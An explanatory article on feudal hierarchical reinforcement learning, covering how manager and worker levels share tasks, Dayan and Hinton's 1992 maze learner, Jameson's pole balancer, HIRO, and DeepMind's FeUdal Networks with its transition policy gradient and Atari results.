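# Feudal Manager and Worker Agents Trained from Environment Reward

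## How a manager and a worker share one task

A feudal agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error and divides its decisions between two levels. The upper level, the manager, sets a goal every few steps and learns from the task's reward. The lower level, the worker, chooses each action and receives a separate reward for meeting the manager's goal. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced the scheme in 1992 with a program that learned to navigate a maze. It belongs to hierarchical reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that make decisions on more than one timescale.

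The usual reason for dividing a task between a manager and a worker is that the task is long. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone whose controller acts every 0.03 seconds, so that a 30-second mission takes 1,000 decisions. If a second controller sets the drone's goal every 3 seconds, it makes only ten decisions about where to go, while the first controller still makes the 1,000 needed to fly. A flat agent, which has one policy and chooses every action directly, has to treat the whole mission as a 1,000-step problem. Bista warns that poor goals, or a lower-level controller that cannot carry them out reliably, can make learning worse than it would be for a flat agent.

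### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. The *state* describes the situation, and the agent uses it to choose what to do; for a simulated robot, it might hold the body's position and the joints' angles and speeds. An *action* is what the agent does in one step, such as applying a set of torques to the joints. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action, and in most modern systems it is a neural network. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a reset. The standard formal model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

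The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The survey *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) defines the return as the next reward, plus γ times the one after, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing.

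A *value function* gives the expected return from a state under a particular policy. An action-value function gives the expected return from taking a particular action first and then following the policy. The difference between the two is the *advantage* of the action. If a state is worth 5 on average and one action has an expected return of 7, that action has an advantage of 2, and training makes it more probable. These values are not known in advance, so a second network, the *critic*, is usually trained to estimate them. The manager in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) learns from an advantage of this kind, which is the return that followed minus the critic's estimate.

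An *on-policy* learner uses only experience from its current policy, so it discards its data after each round of updates. An *off-policy* learner can also use experience from earlier policies, which it stores in a replay buffer and draws on repeatedly. It therefore generally needs less interaction with the environment, which matters a great deal on a physical robot. But reusing old experience causes a problem specific to hierarchies, because the manager's stored experience records how an earlier, less skilled version of the worker responded to the manager's goals.

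### One cycle of the loop

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a system called HIRO. One of its tests places a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a bent corridor. At every step, the environment gives a reward equal to minus the ant's distance from a target location. Each of the manager's goals lasts for *c* steps, where *c* is the goal horizon. This example uses a goal horizon of 10.

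At step 0 the manager reads the state and outputs a goal. In HIRO a goal is a desired change in the ant's position and posture. In a one-dimensional example, if the ant is at 2 and the goal is +5, the ant should be at 7 ten steps later. The worker reads the state and the goal and outputs torques for the joints. The environment applies the torques, which move the ant to, say, 2.4, and returns its reward. A fixed formula then gives the worker its goal reward, which is minus the remaining distance, or −4.6. A second formula changes the goal to +4.6 so that the target stays at 7. The worker then acts again. After ten steps the manager reads the state and outputs a new goal, whether or not the ant reached the old one.

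The worker and the manager store their experience separately. The worker stores a record for every step, containing the state, the goal, the action, the goal reward, and the next state and goal. The manager stores one record for every ten steps. For training, HIRO condenses that record to the starting state, the goal, the sum of the ten environment rewards, and the final state. For the manager, setting a goal is therefore a single action that earns a reward, and the worker's actions are part of the environment's response.

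With *c* = 10, the manager makes 100 decisions in an episode of 1,000 steps. It therefore has a much shorter sequence of choices to learn than a flat agent, but also a tenth as many records to learn from. HIRO updates the networks at the same intervals, the worker's at every environment step and the manager's at every tenth.

This loop has changed little since. *FeUdal Networks* also has a horizon of 10, although its manager produces a new goal vector at every step and the worker acts on a blend of the recent ones. In *S3* (2026), a method for continuous control with rare rewards, the manager makes a decision every *c* steps, and the worker's reward depends on how close it comes to the goal. The manager learns from the environment reward plus a term that *S3* adds.

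Choosing goals at fixed intervals is convenient but not necessary. In *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026), the lower level outputs a yes-or-no "done" decision along with each action. The goal stays the same until that decision is yes, and then the upper level picks a new one. A single stream of step-by-step experience can then train both levels, because the done decisions mark where each of the manager's choices begins and ends, and the manager learns only from those boundaries. But unless training influences how long goals last, the agent may declare itself done at every step or never, and either way the manager's separate timescale disappears. Fixing *c* prevents both outcomes, but it ends some goals too early and keeps others for too long.

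### Setting goals and choosing options

Goals are one of two main ways to connect an upper level to a lower one. The other is the options framework. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) set out this framework, and Klissarov and colleagues use it as the common language of their survey. An option is a behaviour with three parts: a policy for choosing actions, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and a set of states in which the behaviour may start. In the 1999 paper's example, open-the-door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option terminates when the door is open, and it may start only where a door is present. The upper level is a policy over options. It picks an option, which runs until it terminates, and then picks again. An ordinary action counts as an option that lasts one step, so the upper level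 can choose both single actions and longer behaviours.

A feudal manager outputs a description of a result, such as a position to reach or a direction to move in, and a single worker network takes that description as input. In the simplest case, the upper level of an options agent instead picks a sub-policy from a short list by its index, which has no meaning beyond what that sub-policy does. Because a feudal manager's goals can vary continuously, a worker that has practised the goals +3 and +5 has some chance of achieving +4 without separate training. Having sub-policies 3 and 5 does not give an options agent a sub-policy 4.

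Goals and options are formally similar. Klissarov and colleagues point out that one can treat a goal as the label of an option, with as many options as there are possible goals. In practice, a goal is useful because it describes a result. A formula can compare that result with what happened and reward the worker immediately, even before the task has given any reward. An option index doesn't describe a result, so the designer must either supply a separate reward for each option or train the options on the environment reward.

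The best-known method that takes the second course is option-critic, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017. It learns the options and their termination conditions directly from the task. Vezhnevets and colleagues observe that options learned this way tend to degenerate, with either one option solving the whole task or the upper level switching options at every step. Designers usually add penalties to prevent this. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic on their ant tasks and got none to work reasonably. They attribute the failure mainly to training the sub-policies on the environment reward, from which it is hard to learn even to walk. Their versions were their own adaptations of a method designed for discrete actions, so the result is weak evidence against options in general. It does illustrate the purpose of a goal reward, which lets the ant practise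 moving to nearby points long before it first reaches the target.

### Two meanings of "end to end"

Papers on hierarchical agents often describe their training as "end to end", and the phrase covers two different arrangements.

In the first, one gradient passes through both levels. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights according to a gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would alter some objective. If the manager's goal is a vector that feeds into the worker's network, the calculation can run from the worker's actions back through the goal to the manager's weights. The two levels then act as one large network, with the goal as a narrow layer in the middle. FeUdal Networks would have allowed this, since every part of the architecture is differentiable. Vezhnevets and colleagues decided against it and let no gradient pass between worker and manager. With a shared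 gradient, nothing would make a goal vector stand for a place or a direction, and it would become one more internal variable of the network.

In the second arrangement, both levels learn at the same time from the same task, but the manager maximizes the environment reward and the worker maximizes the goal reward. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "end-to-end" in this sense. It describes training the two policies "concurrently in an end-to-end fashion", and its worker has no direct access to the environment reward. In staged training, by contrast, the designer first teaches the worker a set of skills, then freezes it and trains a manager on top.

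Most feudal systems, including HIRO and *FeUdal Networks*, are end to end only in the second sense, though the worker in *FeUdal Networks* receives the environment reward as well as the goal reward. The term "end to end" can mislead readers of an abstract into thinking that task success shapes every weight in the agent. In a strictly feudal system, task success affects the worker only indirectly, through the goals the manager learns to choose.

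Separate objectives have a drawback, which Murphy illustrates with two actions that both complete the current goal and earn the same immediate reward. One leaves the agent close to many valuable further goals, and the other leaves it trapped. A worker trained to value each goal in isolation does not learn to prefer the first action. Murphy addresses this by adding to the worker's value estimate the value of the state in which the manager will make its next choice.

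The manager and worker can also share one objective without passing a gradient through the goal. The note by Murphy combines several losses, and its main term is the environment return that the two policies earn together. Since the choice of goal may be discrete, each policy gets its own estimate of how its choices affected that return. *HiPER* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, similarly calculates one advantage for the choice of goal and another for the action taken under that goal, both from the same return. Such systems keep the two timescales of a feudal agent, but the worker no longer maximises a separate goal reward.

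### Two credit problems

After an episode, an agent has to work out which of its decisions led to the outcome. Bista separates two forms of this problem for a manager and a worker. The first is credit assignment across time, which means identifying which of hundreds of steps caused the reward. Every reinforcement learner faces this problem, and it gets harder as rewards become rarer and arrive later. It is easier for a manager than for a flat agent, because the manager has to assign credit among 100 goals rather than 1,000 actions.

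The second problem is credit assignment between levels, which a flat agent doesn't have. Suppose one of the manager's records shows a goal of +5, a final displacement of +1 and a poor sum of rewards. There may have been a wall at +2, in which case the goal was a mistake, or the way may have been clear and the worker, early in its training, fell over. Comparing the goal with the result shows that the worker missed, but not whether a better worker would have got there. The ant can also miss its goal and stumble into a high-reward spot, and the goal then gets credit in the manager's record even though the worker never carried it out.

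The error matters because both levels are still learning. If the manager is penalized when the worker fails to reach a sound goal, it will stop proposing that goal, and the worker will then get less practice at the movement it failed to make.

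## Feudal reinforcement learning in 1992

The original feudal system deals with this problem by rewarding a worker purely for obedience and by letting a manager learn only from commands that the levels below carried out. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) modelled the system on a feudal estate, where each lord commands subordinates and must satisfy a lord above him. The hierarchy can have many levels. Only the bottom level acts in the environment, and each level between the top and bottom is a worker to the level above and a manager to the level below.

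A goal in this system is a command, such as "go south". The commands have no built-in meaning for the worker. It receives the current command as part of its state and learns from its rewards how to act under each one.

### Reward hiding and information hiding

Reward hiding means that a manager rewards its worker for carrying out a command, whether or not the result helps with the manager's own task. The worker is rewarded even for meeting a badly chosen goal, but if it misses its goal it gets nothing, even if it happens to produce the outcome its manager needed.

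Hinton had been working towards this rule for several years. He proposed in the abstract of a 1986 talk, *Learning in Massively Parallel Nets*, that modules in a large network could set up "reinforcement schedules" for the modules below them, so that learning would scale to bigger problems. He then argued for separating the rewards in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (1987). A system that has set itself a goal can learn to reach it, and the skill may be useful later even if the goal was a mistake this time. The system can therefore assign credit for choosing a goal separately from credit for achieving it. In the 1992 system, this separation lets the lower levels become competent before the agent has ever completed the whole task. Later designs often relax the rule by also giving the worker some environment reward.

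Information hiding limits what each level observes. A manager observes the state only as finely as its own choices require. For example, a manager that moves the agent between quarters of a maze needs to observe which quarter the agent is in, but not which square. A worker does not observe the command its manager received from above, and a manager does not observe the choices its worker made to carry out a command. The manager needs information only about whether the worker satisfied the command and the cost of doing so. This is meant to keep each level's learning problem small. If every level observed all the commands above it, the lowest level's state space would be as large as the whole problem's.

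### The maze learner

Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a grid maze in which the agent has to find a target square without knowing its location. Their illustration is an 8×8 grid with a U-shaped barrier. They divide the grid into four quarters, each quarter into four areas, and each area into four squares. There is one manager for the whole maze, one for each quarter, and one for each area.

A manager can give up to five commands. Four are to move north, south, east or west. The fifth, written as an asterisk, is to search for the target within the current region, and a flat agent has no use for it. The top level is always under the search command, since there is nowhere outside the maze to go. At the lowest level only the four moves are possible, because the agent cannot search within a single square.

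Each manager learns by Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of action values, called Q-values. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, standard Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state, and α sets how far each update moves the old estimate. In the maze, the Q-values represent path lengths, so the best action is the one with the shortest remaining path. A manager looks up its Q-values by two things: the agent's location, at the level of detail just below the manager's own, and the command the manager has received from above.

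Suppose the agent is in the north-eastern quarter and the top manager commands "south". The quarter's manager compares the Q-values of the four compass moves for that command and for whichever of its four areas the agent is in. Each Q-value estimates the path length to either of the two areas just across the southern border. If the barrier blocks the direct way, the manager may choose "west". The manager of the agent's current area then compares moves between single squares in the same way, and the agent moves one square. The managers choose partly at random, with better actions more probable, so that the agent keeps exploring.

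After giving a command, a manager chooses again only when the state changes at its own level, so goals have no fixed horizon. The manager of a quarter chooses again when the agent enters a different area, and the top manager chooses again when the agent enters a different quarter.

### Learning only from obeyed commands

A single step can change the agent's location at several levels at once, for example when it crosses the border between two quarters. The system considers an update at each of those levels, but makes it only if the change matches what the managers ordered at all the lower levels. If the quarter's manager commanded "west" and the agent instead crossed the area's southern edge, that manager learns nothing from the move. Dayan and Hinton explain that managers should "only learn from the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers".

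This is an early, crude solution to credit assignment between levels. Because the manager ignores the worker's failures, poor execution cannot lower the value of a sound command, and a lucky accident cannot raise the value of a command that nobody carried out. However, the manager discards much of its experience, especially early in training, when most commands fail. The worker might also pursue an impossible command, such as searching for the target in the wrong region, forever. Dayan and Hinton note that such cases require a time-out, but they do not specify how it changes the manager's Q-values.

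The rule also determines the order in which the levels learn. At first, learning runs entirely from the bottom up, because a manager can learn almost nothing until its workers can carry out its commands. Later, the top levels learn good commands quickly because they have far fewer states to evaluate, and those commands then guide the levels below.

### The experiment

The main test used a similar maze of 32×32 squares and compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning. After various amounts of training, up to 500 iterations, Dayan and Hinton measured how many steps the agent took to reach the target, averaged over all possible test locations. The feudal system was slower at first. It wasted many actions on moves that did not carry out a higher-level command, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible moves or search in the wrong places. It later overtook Q-learning and reached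 the target much more quickly.

They attribute the later advantage to exploration. When the top levels favour a distant part of the maze, a few large-scale commands can take the agent straight there, whereas a flat learner has to cross the maze square by square. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the feudal system overtook the flat one after fewer iterations when the task was more complex.

Dayan and Hinton then moved the target. The feudal system was again slow to stop searching in the old place, but then explored efficiently. Its lower levels had learned how to get around the whole maze, including moves between quarters that were not needed to reach the first target, whereas the flat learner's values all concerned the route to that target.

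The evidence is thin by later standards. Dayan and Hinton caution that they made little effort to optimise the learning parameters, so the curves need careful interpretation. The baseline, one-step Q-learning, is also weak because it passes information about the target back by only one square per update, which is very slow in a large maze. A flat learner that passed this information back faster might have narrowed the gap. The experiment does show that separate rewards let several levels learn at the same time, and that what the lower levels learn remains useful when the task changes.

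### The limits of the design

Each worker has to learn to satisfy every command its manager might give, even those that no good route needs. In the 8×8 maze, a flat learner stores 64 × 4 = 256 Q-values, one for each square and move. The lowest feudal level alone needs a separate set for each of five commands, or 1,280 in total. Most of this learning is wasted when there is a single fixed target, so Dayan and Hinton expected the method to be most useful where the tasks can change.

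The design also relies on a sensible partition of the maze, which Dayan and Hinton supplied by hand. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, point out that the designer fixes both the commands and their reward functions before learning begins. Dayan and Hinton suggested that a manager could loosen this requirement by recording the state changes it has observed and using the resulting states as goals. HIRO's goals, which describe a desired change of state, are close to that idea. Other tasks may have no natural partition. In an undergraduate thesis, *Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning to Balance Conflicting Sub-Problems*, Robertson (2005) adapted the method to a grid world in which a creature had to manage hunger, thirst and health. The method was hard to adapt and proved inefficient, though one student's modified version is weak evidence about the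 original.

Even in the maze, the partition produced some poor routes. The learned moves were generally correct except on one side of the barrier, and in at least one square the agent preferred north when south was better. The rewards naturally lead to detours because a worker told to leave a region to the south does equally well wherever it crosses the border, even if one crossing leaves the agent much further from the target.

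The most serious problem comes from information hiding. Suppose the barrier cuts an area in two. The way south is open from one side but requires a long detour from the other, yet the area's manager sees the same state either way. What happens next depends on details hidden from the manager, so its task is no longer a Markov decision process. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that this can make a problem insoluble. Dietterich (1999), in *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, called their way of discarding information "unsafe" and gave it as the reason they could prove nothing about whether the Q-values eventually settle.

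Dietterich's work nevertheless supports the motive for hiding information. His method, MAXQ, uses a hierarchy of subtasks that the designer defines, and he set out five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state. In his taxi example, the passenger's destination is irrelevant while the taxi is on its way to the pickup. MAXQ needed 632 values when it ignored such details, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. When it kept them, it needed 14,000 and learned more slowly than flat Q-learning.

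Convergence proofs for feudal systems came much later, and they assume that the manager sees the full state. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos, 2023) proves that a manager's Q-learning converges if the worker's policy does. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) extends the guarantee to two levels whose updates depend on each other, for finite sets of states, actions and goals. Neither result covers the maze learner, because its upper levels see the maze only coarsely.

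### Jameson's pole balancer

John Jameson independently built a two-level system with a similar division of rewards. Dayan and Hinton cite it as work from 1992, although his manuscript, *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics*, is dated March 1990. Its task is to balance a pole hinged to a cart while keeping the cart near the middle of a short track. The pole needs correcting many times a second, but the cart drifts slowly in whichever direction the pole tends to lean.

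Jameson's worker pushes the cart 50 times a second. Once every 40 of those steps, or every 0.8 seconds, the manager sets the angle at which the worker should hold the pole. The worker learns from the squared difference between the actual angle and the commanded one. The manager learns from the environment's signal, which depends on both the pole's angle and the cart's position. Unlike Dayan and Hinton, Jameson trained them in stages, with the worker practising on random commands before the manager began to learn.

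The two-level controller succeeded in 9 of 10 runs, against 6 of 30 for a single-level controller acting at the same rate. But slowing the single-level controller to 25 actions a second, without adding a hierarchy, raised its successes to 15 of 30. Jameson attributes this improvement to there being fewer steps between an action and its effect on the cart. Some of the manager's advantage may therefore come from making decisions less often.

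Jameson also tried giving both levels the same environment reward. The worker generally learned to ignore the manager, because the commands did not affect its reward and only disturbed its balancing. He then added a training term that forced the worker's predicted return to depend on the command. The worker then responded reliably, but often in ways that did not help the manager, and only 5 of 15 runs solved the task. Dayan and Hinton's summary that both versions learned "very effectively" overstates this version's results. The comparison favours a separate goal reward, although the more successful version also benefited from Jameson's knowledge that the pole's angle was the right thing to command.

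## FeUdal Networks, the 2017 architecture

Dayan and Hinton divided their maze into regions by hand, and Jameson chose the pole's angle as the quantity to command. When the agent sees only the screen of a video game, the designer has no obvious choice. Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind built FeUdal Networks (FuN) for this case in 2017. FuN's manager learns its own way of describing the situation, and each goal it sets is a direction in which that description should change.

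### From the screen to an action

At every step *t*, a convolutional network, the usual type for images, converts the screen into a list of numbers, z_t, which both the manager and the worker use as input. The manager passes z_t through one further layer to obtain its *latent state*, s_t. "Latent" means that the designer has not assigned a meaning to any of the numbers in s_t. Training determines whether one of them tracks, say, the player's height on the screen.

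A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then reads s_t and outputs a vector ĝ_t. FuN divides this vector by its own length to produce the goal:

g_t = ĝ_t / ‖ĝ_t‖

Every goal has a length of 1, so it specifies which way the latent state should move over the next *c* steps but not how far. Vezhnevets and colleagues preferred directions to target positions partly because they expected a worker to shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it could reach an arbitrary point. They also reasoned that a single direction can be useful in many situations, for example when it amounts to evading an enemy or swimming up for air.

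The manager outputs a new goal at every step, and occasionally a random one to encourage exploration. FuN adds up the last *c* goals, so that the worker's instructions change smoothly, and a learned linear map φ compresses the sum into 16 numbers:

w_t = φ(sum of the last c goals)

Meanwhile, the worker's own recurrent network reads z_t and outputs a matrix U_t, which has a row of 16 numbers for each action in the game. Multiplying a row by w_t, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives that action's score. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into probabilities:

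π_t = softmax(U_t w_t)

Suppose w_t has two numbers instead of 16, and the game has three actions, with rows (2, 0) for left, (−1, 1) for right and (0, 3) for fire. If w_t is (1, 0), the scores are 2, −1 and 0, and the worker moves left with 84% probability. If the manager's goals reverse and w_t becomes (−1, 0), the scores are −2, 1 and 0, and the worker moves right with 71% probability.

In FuN, φ has no bias, the constant that most network layers add to their output. With a bias, φ could learn to output the same w_t for every goal, and the worker could then choose its actions using U_t alone. Jameson's worker similarly learned to ignore its manager when both levels received the same reward. Without a bias, φ cannot produce a constant non-zero output, so Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that the goal always influences the policy.

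A goal can still influence the worker without the worker following it, though. The worker could respond by moving the latent state in an unrelated direction, and FuN relies on the goal reward to discourage this. Leaving out the bias also doesn't prevent the manager from outputting the same goal at every step, which would have the same effect as a bias.

### The dilated LSTM

Both recurrent networks are based on long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that learns what to keep in its memory and what to discard. The worker has a standard LSTM, which updates its whole memory at every step, so information from hundreds of steps ago has to survive hundreds of updates. This also makes training difficult, because the gradient has to travel back through each update.

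For the manager, Vezhnevets and colleagues designed a *dilated LSTM*. It divides the memory into *r* groups and updates only one group per step, in rotation. With *r* = 10, the first group updates at steps 0, 10 and 20, and the second at steps 1, 11 and 21. All the groups share the same weights. During training, FuN sends gradients back through 400 steps, but each group updates only 40 times in that span.

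The manager still processes every screen and can revise its goal each time, because one of the groups in its dilated LSTM updates at each step. In the earlier clockwork recurrent network, by contrast, the top level runs at a fixed, slow pace. The dilated LSTM pools its last *c* results to produce its output.

The dilation *r* controls how slowly the manager's memory changes, and the goal horizon *c* controls how far ahead each goal is set. Vezhnevets and colleagues set both to 10.

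### Training the two levels

No gradient passes from the worker to the manager. When the worker learns from an action, the gradient adjusts the worker's network and φ, then stops at the goal. The two levels do share the perceptual network that produces z_t, so they are not entirely separate. But the only thing that teaches the manager which goals to choose is the environment reward, through this update:

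∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

Here θ stands for the manager's weights, and A_t is the advantage. The cosine compares the direction of the goal with that of the change in the latent state over the next *c* steps. It is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The update turns the goal towards the direction of that change if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse.

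Suppose the manager's goal was "east", but the worker went north and the agent scored well. A standard policy gradient would make "east" more likely. FuN's update instead turns the goal towards north, because it credits the movement that took place rather than the one the manager requested. The 1992 maze learner would have discarded this experience because the worker had disobeyed.

FuN treats the latent states as constants when it computes this gradient. Otherwise, training could raise the cosine by changing how the manager represents the game's states, without improving its goals.

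The worker's goal reward also uses the cosine:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1 to c

For each of the last ten steps, the formula compares the goal set at that step with the movement since then, and averages the results. The worker maximises the environment return plus α times the return from these goal rewards, where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a "softer approach" than Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding. The two levels can also have different discount factors, so that the worker concentrates on immediate rewards while the manager gives more weight to distant ones.

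### The transition policy gradient

The manager's update looks like a rule of thumb, but Vezhnevets and colleagues show that it follows from the standard theory of policy gradients under one strong assumption. They call it the *transition policy gradient*. (Klissarov and colleagues call the same rule the "directional policy gradient".)

The derivation starts with a manager that picks a behaviour lasting exactly *c* steps. Because the worker and the game are both unpredictable, the same choice can lead to different end states. Let p(s_{t+c} | s_t, g_t) be the probability of ending in s_{t+c} after starting in s_t with goal g_t. The manager's weights determine the goal, which determines these probabilities. The manager and worker together therefore act as a single policy that picks an end state *c* steps away, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call the transition policy.

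The policy gradient theorem applies to the transition policy as it would to any other. It gives the direction in which to adjust the manager's weights:

E[ (R_t − V(s_t)) ∇_θ log p(s_{t+c} | s_t, g_t) ]

This expression skips over the worker's individual actions, and only the start and the end matter. To use it, though, the manager needs a formula for p. FuN assumes that the direction of the latent change follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is the equivalent of a bell curve for directions. It has a single peak and falls away equally on every side. FuN places the peak at the goal:

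p(s_{t+c} | s_t, g_t) ∝ exp( cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t) )

The logarithm of the distribution's density is the cosine plus a constant. Turning the goal rotates the distribution without changing its shape, so the constant is the same for every goal and disappears from the gradient. The manager's update is therefore the advantage times the gradient of the cosine.

The assumption is false at the start of training, when the worker's movements have little to do with the goal. It can remain false later. If a wall blocks the way, the worker may go round it on either side, so the true distribution has two peaks and few attempts end in the direction of the goal. FuN's formula also gives the distribution the same spread everywhere, as if the worker were equally reliable in every direction and situation. And because the cosine ignores distance, a small movement counts as much as a large one in the same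 direction.

The derivation also simplifies what FuN does. It assumes that the worker follows one goal for *c* steps, but in FuN the worker acts on a blend of goals that changes at every step. The worker also receives the environment reward, which may lead it away from the goal.

Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that training makes the assumption more accurate. The worker's goal reward is based on the same cosine, so a worker that learns to earn it produces movements that cluster around the goal. They expect the approximation to hold "reasonably well", but they do not measure the distribution of movements directly. Where the approximation fails, the update still pulls goals towards changes that preceded high returns, but is no longer the true gradient of the return.

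### Experiments on Atari games

Vezhnevets and colleagues mainly compare FuN with a flat agent that has the same convolutional network followed by a standard LSTM, and roughly the same number of parameters. Both agents learn by A3C, an on-policy method that runs many copies of the game in parallel (32 here). For each method, they ran 100 experiments with randomly sampled settings, such as the learning rate and, for FuN, the weight α. Their learning curves average the five agents with the best final scores, so the curves show what each method can achieve with good settings and some luck, but are a poor guide to a typical run.

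The most prominent result is on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game where the player must get past lethal traps and collect a key to earn any reward. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps, then visited several others and scored up to 2,600 points. The LSTM took more than 300 million steps to solve the first room, which is worth 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million steps. It achieved this only after Vezhnevets and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for it.

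The researchers also checked which later states best matched the manager's goals in the first room. The matches clustered at recognisable places, including the ladder and the key, which other researchers had chosen by hand as goals for the same game.

Some of FuN's advantage over the LSTM may come from its manager's higher discount factor, which was 0.999 compared with the LSTM's 0.99. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999, but less than 1% at 0.99.

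The score is no longer remarkable. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) reports a median of 5,108 points for Wayfarer, an agent that discovers options without using the game's reward. It also lists 2,524 for DreamerV3, a flat agent that learns a model of the game, and 4,753 for a human player. Wayfarer trained for only 50 million steps, and its figure comes from all of its runs, not the best five of 100.

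FuN has a real weakness when rewards are sparse. Until the first reward arrives, the worker can practise following goals, but the manager has no basis for preferring one goal to another. Lintunen and Machado go further, arguing that FuN and similar methods have "no signal to build on" in this setting because the environment reward determines which behaviours they learn. That claim is too strong for FuN on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it did find the key.

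On ten other Atari games, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both the LSTM and FuN's manager. The results were mixed:

| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| FuN clearly ahead | *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar*, *Enduro*, *Frostbite* |
| About equal | *Hero*, *Space Invaders* |
| LSTM ahead | *Seaquest*, *Breakout*, *Alien* |

The largest gaps were on *Frostbite*, where FuN scored seven times as much as any other agent, and *Enduro*, where every LSTM failed completely. *Enduro* is a racing game that requires a long stretch of accelerating and steering before the first reward. On *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, the best agent was an LSTM with the lower discount factor. Vezhnevets and colleagues infer that these two games reward quick reactions and need little long-term credit assignment. FuN's advantage is mostly on games where they would expect long-term credit assignment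 to matter, although they offer no such explanation for *Alien*.

The LSTM performed significantly worse when its gradients were sent back through 100 steps instead of 40, a change meant to let it learn from longer sequences. FuN performed well with 400 steps.

After 200 million steps, FuN scored about the same as option-critic on *Seaquest*, twice as high on *Ms. Pac-Man*, over three times as high on *Zaxxon* and more than 20 times as high on *Asterix*. Vezhnevets and colleagues took option-critic's scores from its original paper, where it performed about as well as DQN, an older flat agent. They point out that their LSTM baseline is much stronger than DQN. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of goals from the benefit of a better learning algorithm.

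*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* examines what the worker learned by recording some of the manager's goals in *Seaquest*, then holding one fixed for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the screen, and one sent it up for air. This is good evidence that the worker responds differently to different goals, sometimes in useful ways, even on a game where FuN did not have the best score.

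### Memory tasks and transfer

Four more tasks test memory in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab. In the water maze, the agent has to find a hidden platform in a circular pool, then find it again from new starting points. In the T-maze, it has to remember which of two objects carries a reward, and a harder version also varies the length of the corridors. In the non-match task, the agent sees an object in one room and must choose a different object in the next.

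FuN learned faster than the LSTM on these tasks and reached higher final rewards. In the water maze, FuN searched widely at first, then circled at the platform's distance from the centre until it found the platform. The LSTM circled at about the same distance each time, apparently without using its memory of where the platform was.

Another experiment tested whether FuN's skills would still work when it had to choose actions more often. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times, which makes exploration and credit assignment easier. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN this way, then removed the repetition so that the agent had to choose every action separately. To compensate, they adjusted the discount factors and multiplied the manager's dilation and goal horizon by four, then continued training.

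The transferred FuN beat every alternative, including FuN and LSTM agents trained from scratch without repetition. Its earlier training helped on every game tested, while the LSTM's helped only on *Ms. Pac-Man*. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that a manager could similarly transfer between robots with different bodies, because its goals do not refer to specific actions. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since they transferred the worker along with the manager and kept training both.

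### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried three alternatives to the way FuN sets and learns goals:

- **Gradients from the worker.** The architecture stays the same, but the worker's gradient trains the manager, and the worker gets no goal reward.
- **Gaussian goals.** The manager samples its goals from a bell curve and learns by a standard policy gradient.
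- **Absolute goals.** Each goal is a target position in the latent space instead of a direction.

All three learned to some extent but did significantly worse than the full system. The first result is the most relevant to whether hierarchy helps, because that agent has FuN's network without its feudal training. The network alone evidently does not explain FuN's scores. However, this ablation changes both the manager's separate update and the worker's goal reward, so it can't show which contributes more. The Gaussian version is a cleaner test of the transition policy gradient, and its result supports that method.

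A fourth version followed Dayan and Hinton more closely by giving the worker only the goal reward. It did better than the other three but worse than the full FuN, so some environment reward helped the worker. Manenti and Iannelli also found that giving the worker some environment reward helped in a small grid world, where learning converged faster. The best weight for the goal reward, α, depended on the game. On *Gravitar* and *Amidar*, higher values of α went with higher scores, while on other games the best value could be below 1.

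Reducing the goal horizon from 10 steps to 1 hurt FuN, but less than the other ablations did. A manager with one-step goals thus keeps much of the benefit, even though the usual argument for having a manager is that it sets goals over longer periods. The manager in this test still had its dilated LSTM, so its memory still changed slowly.

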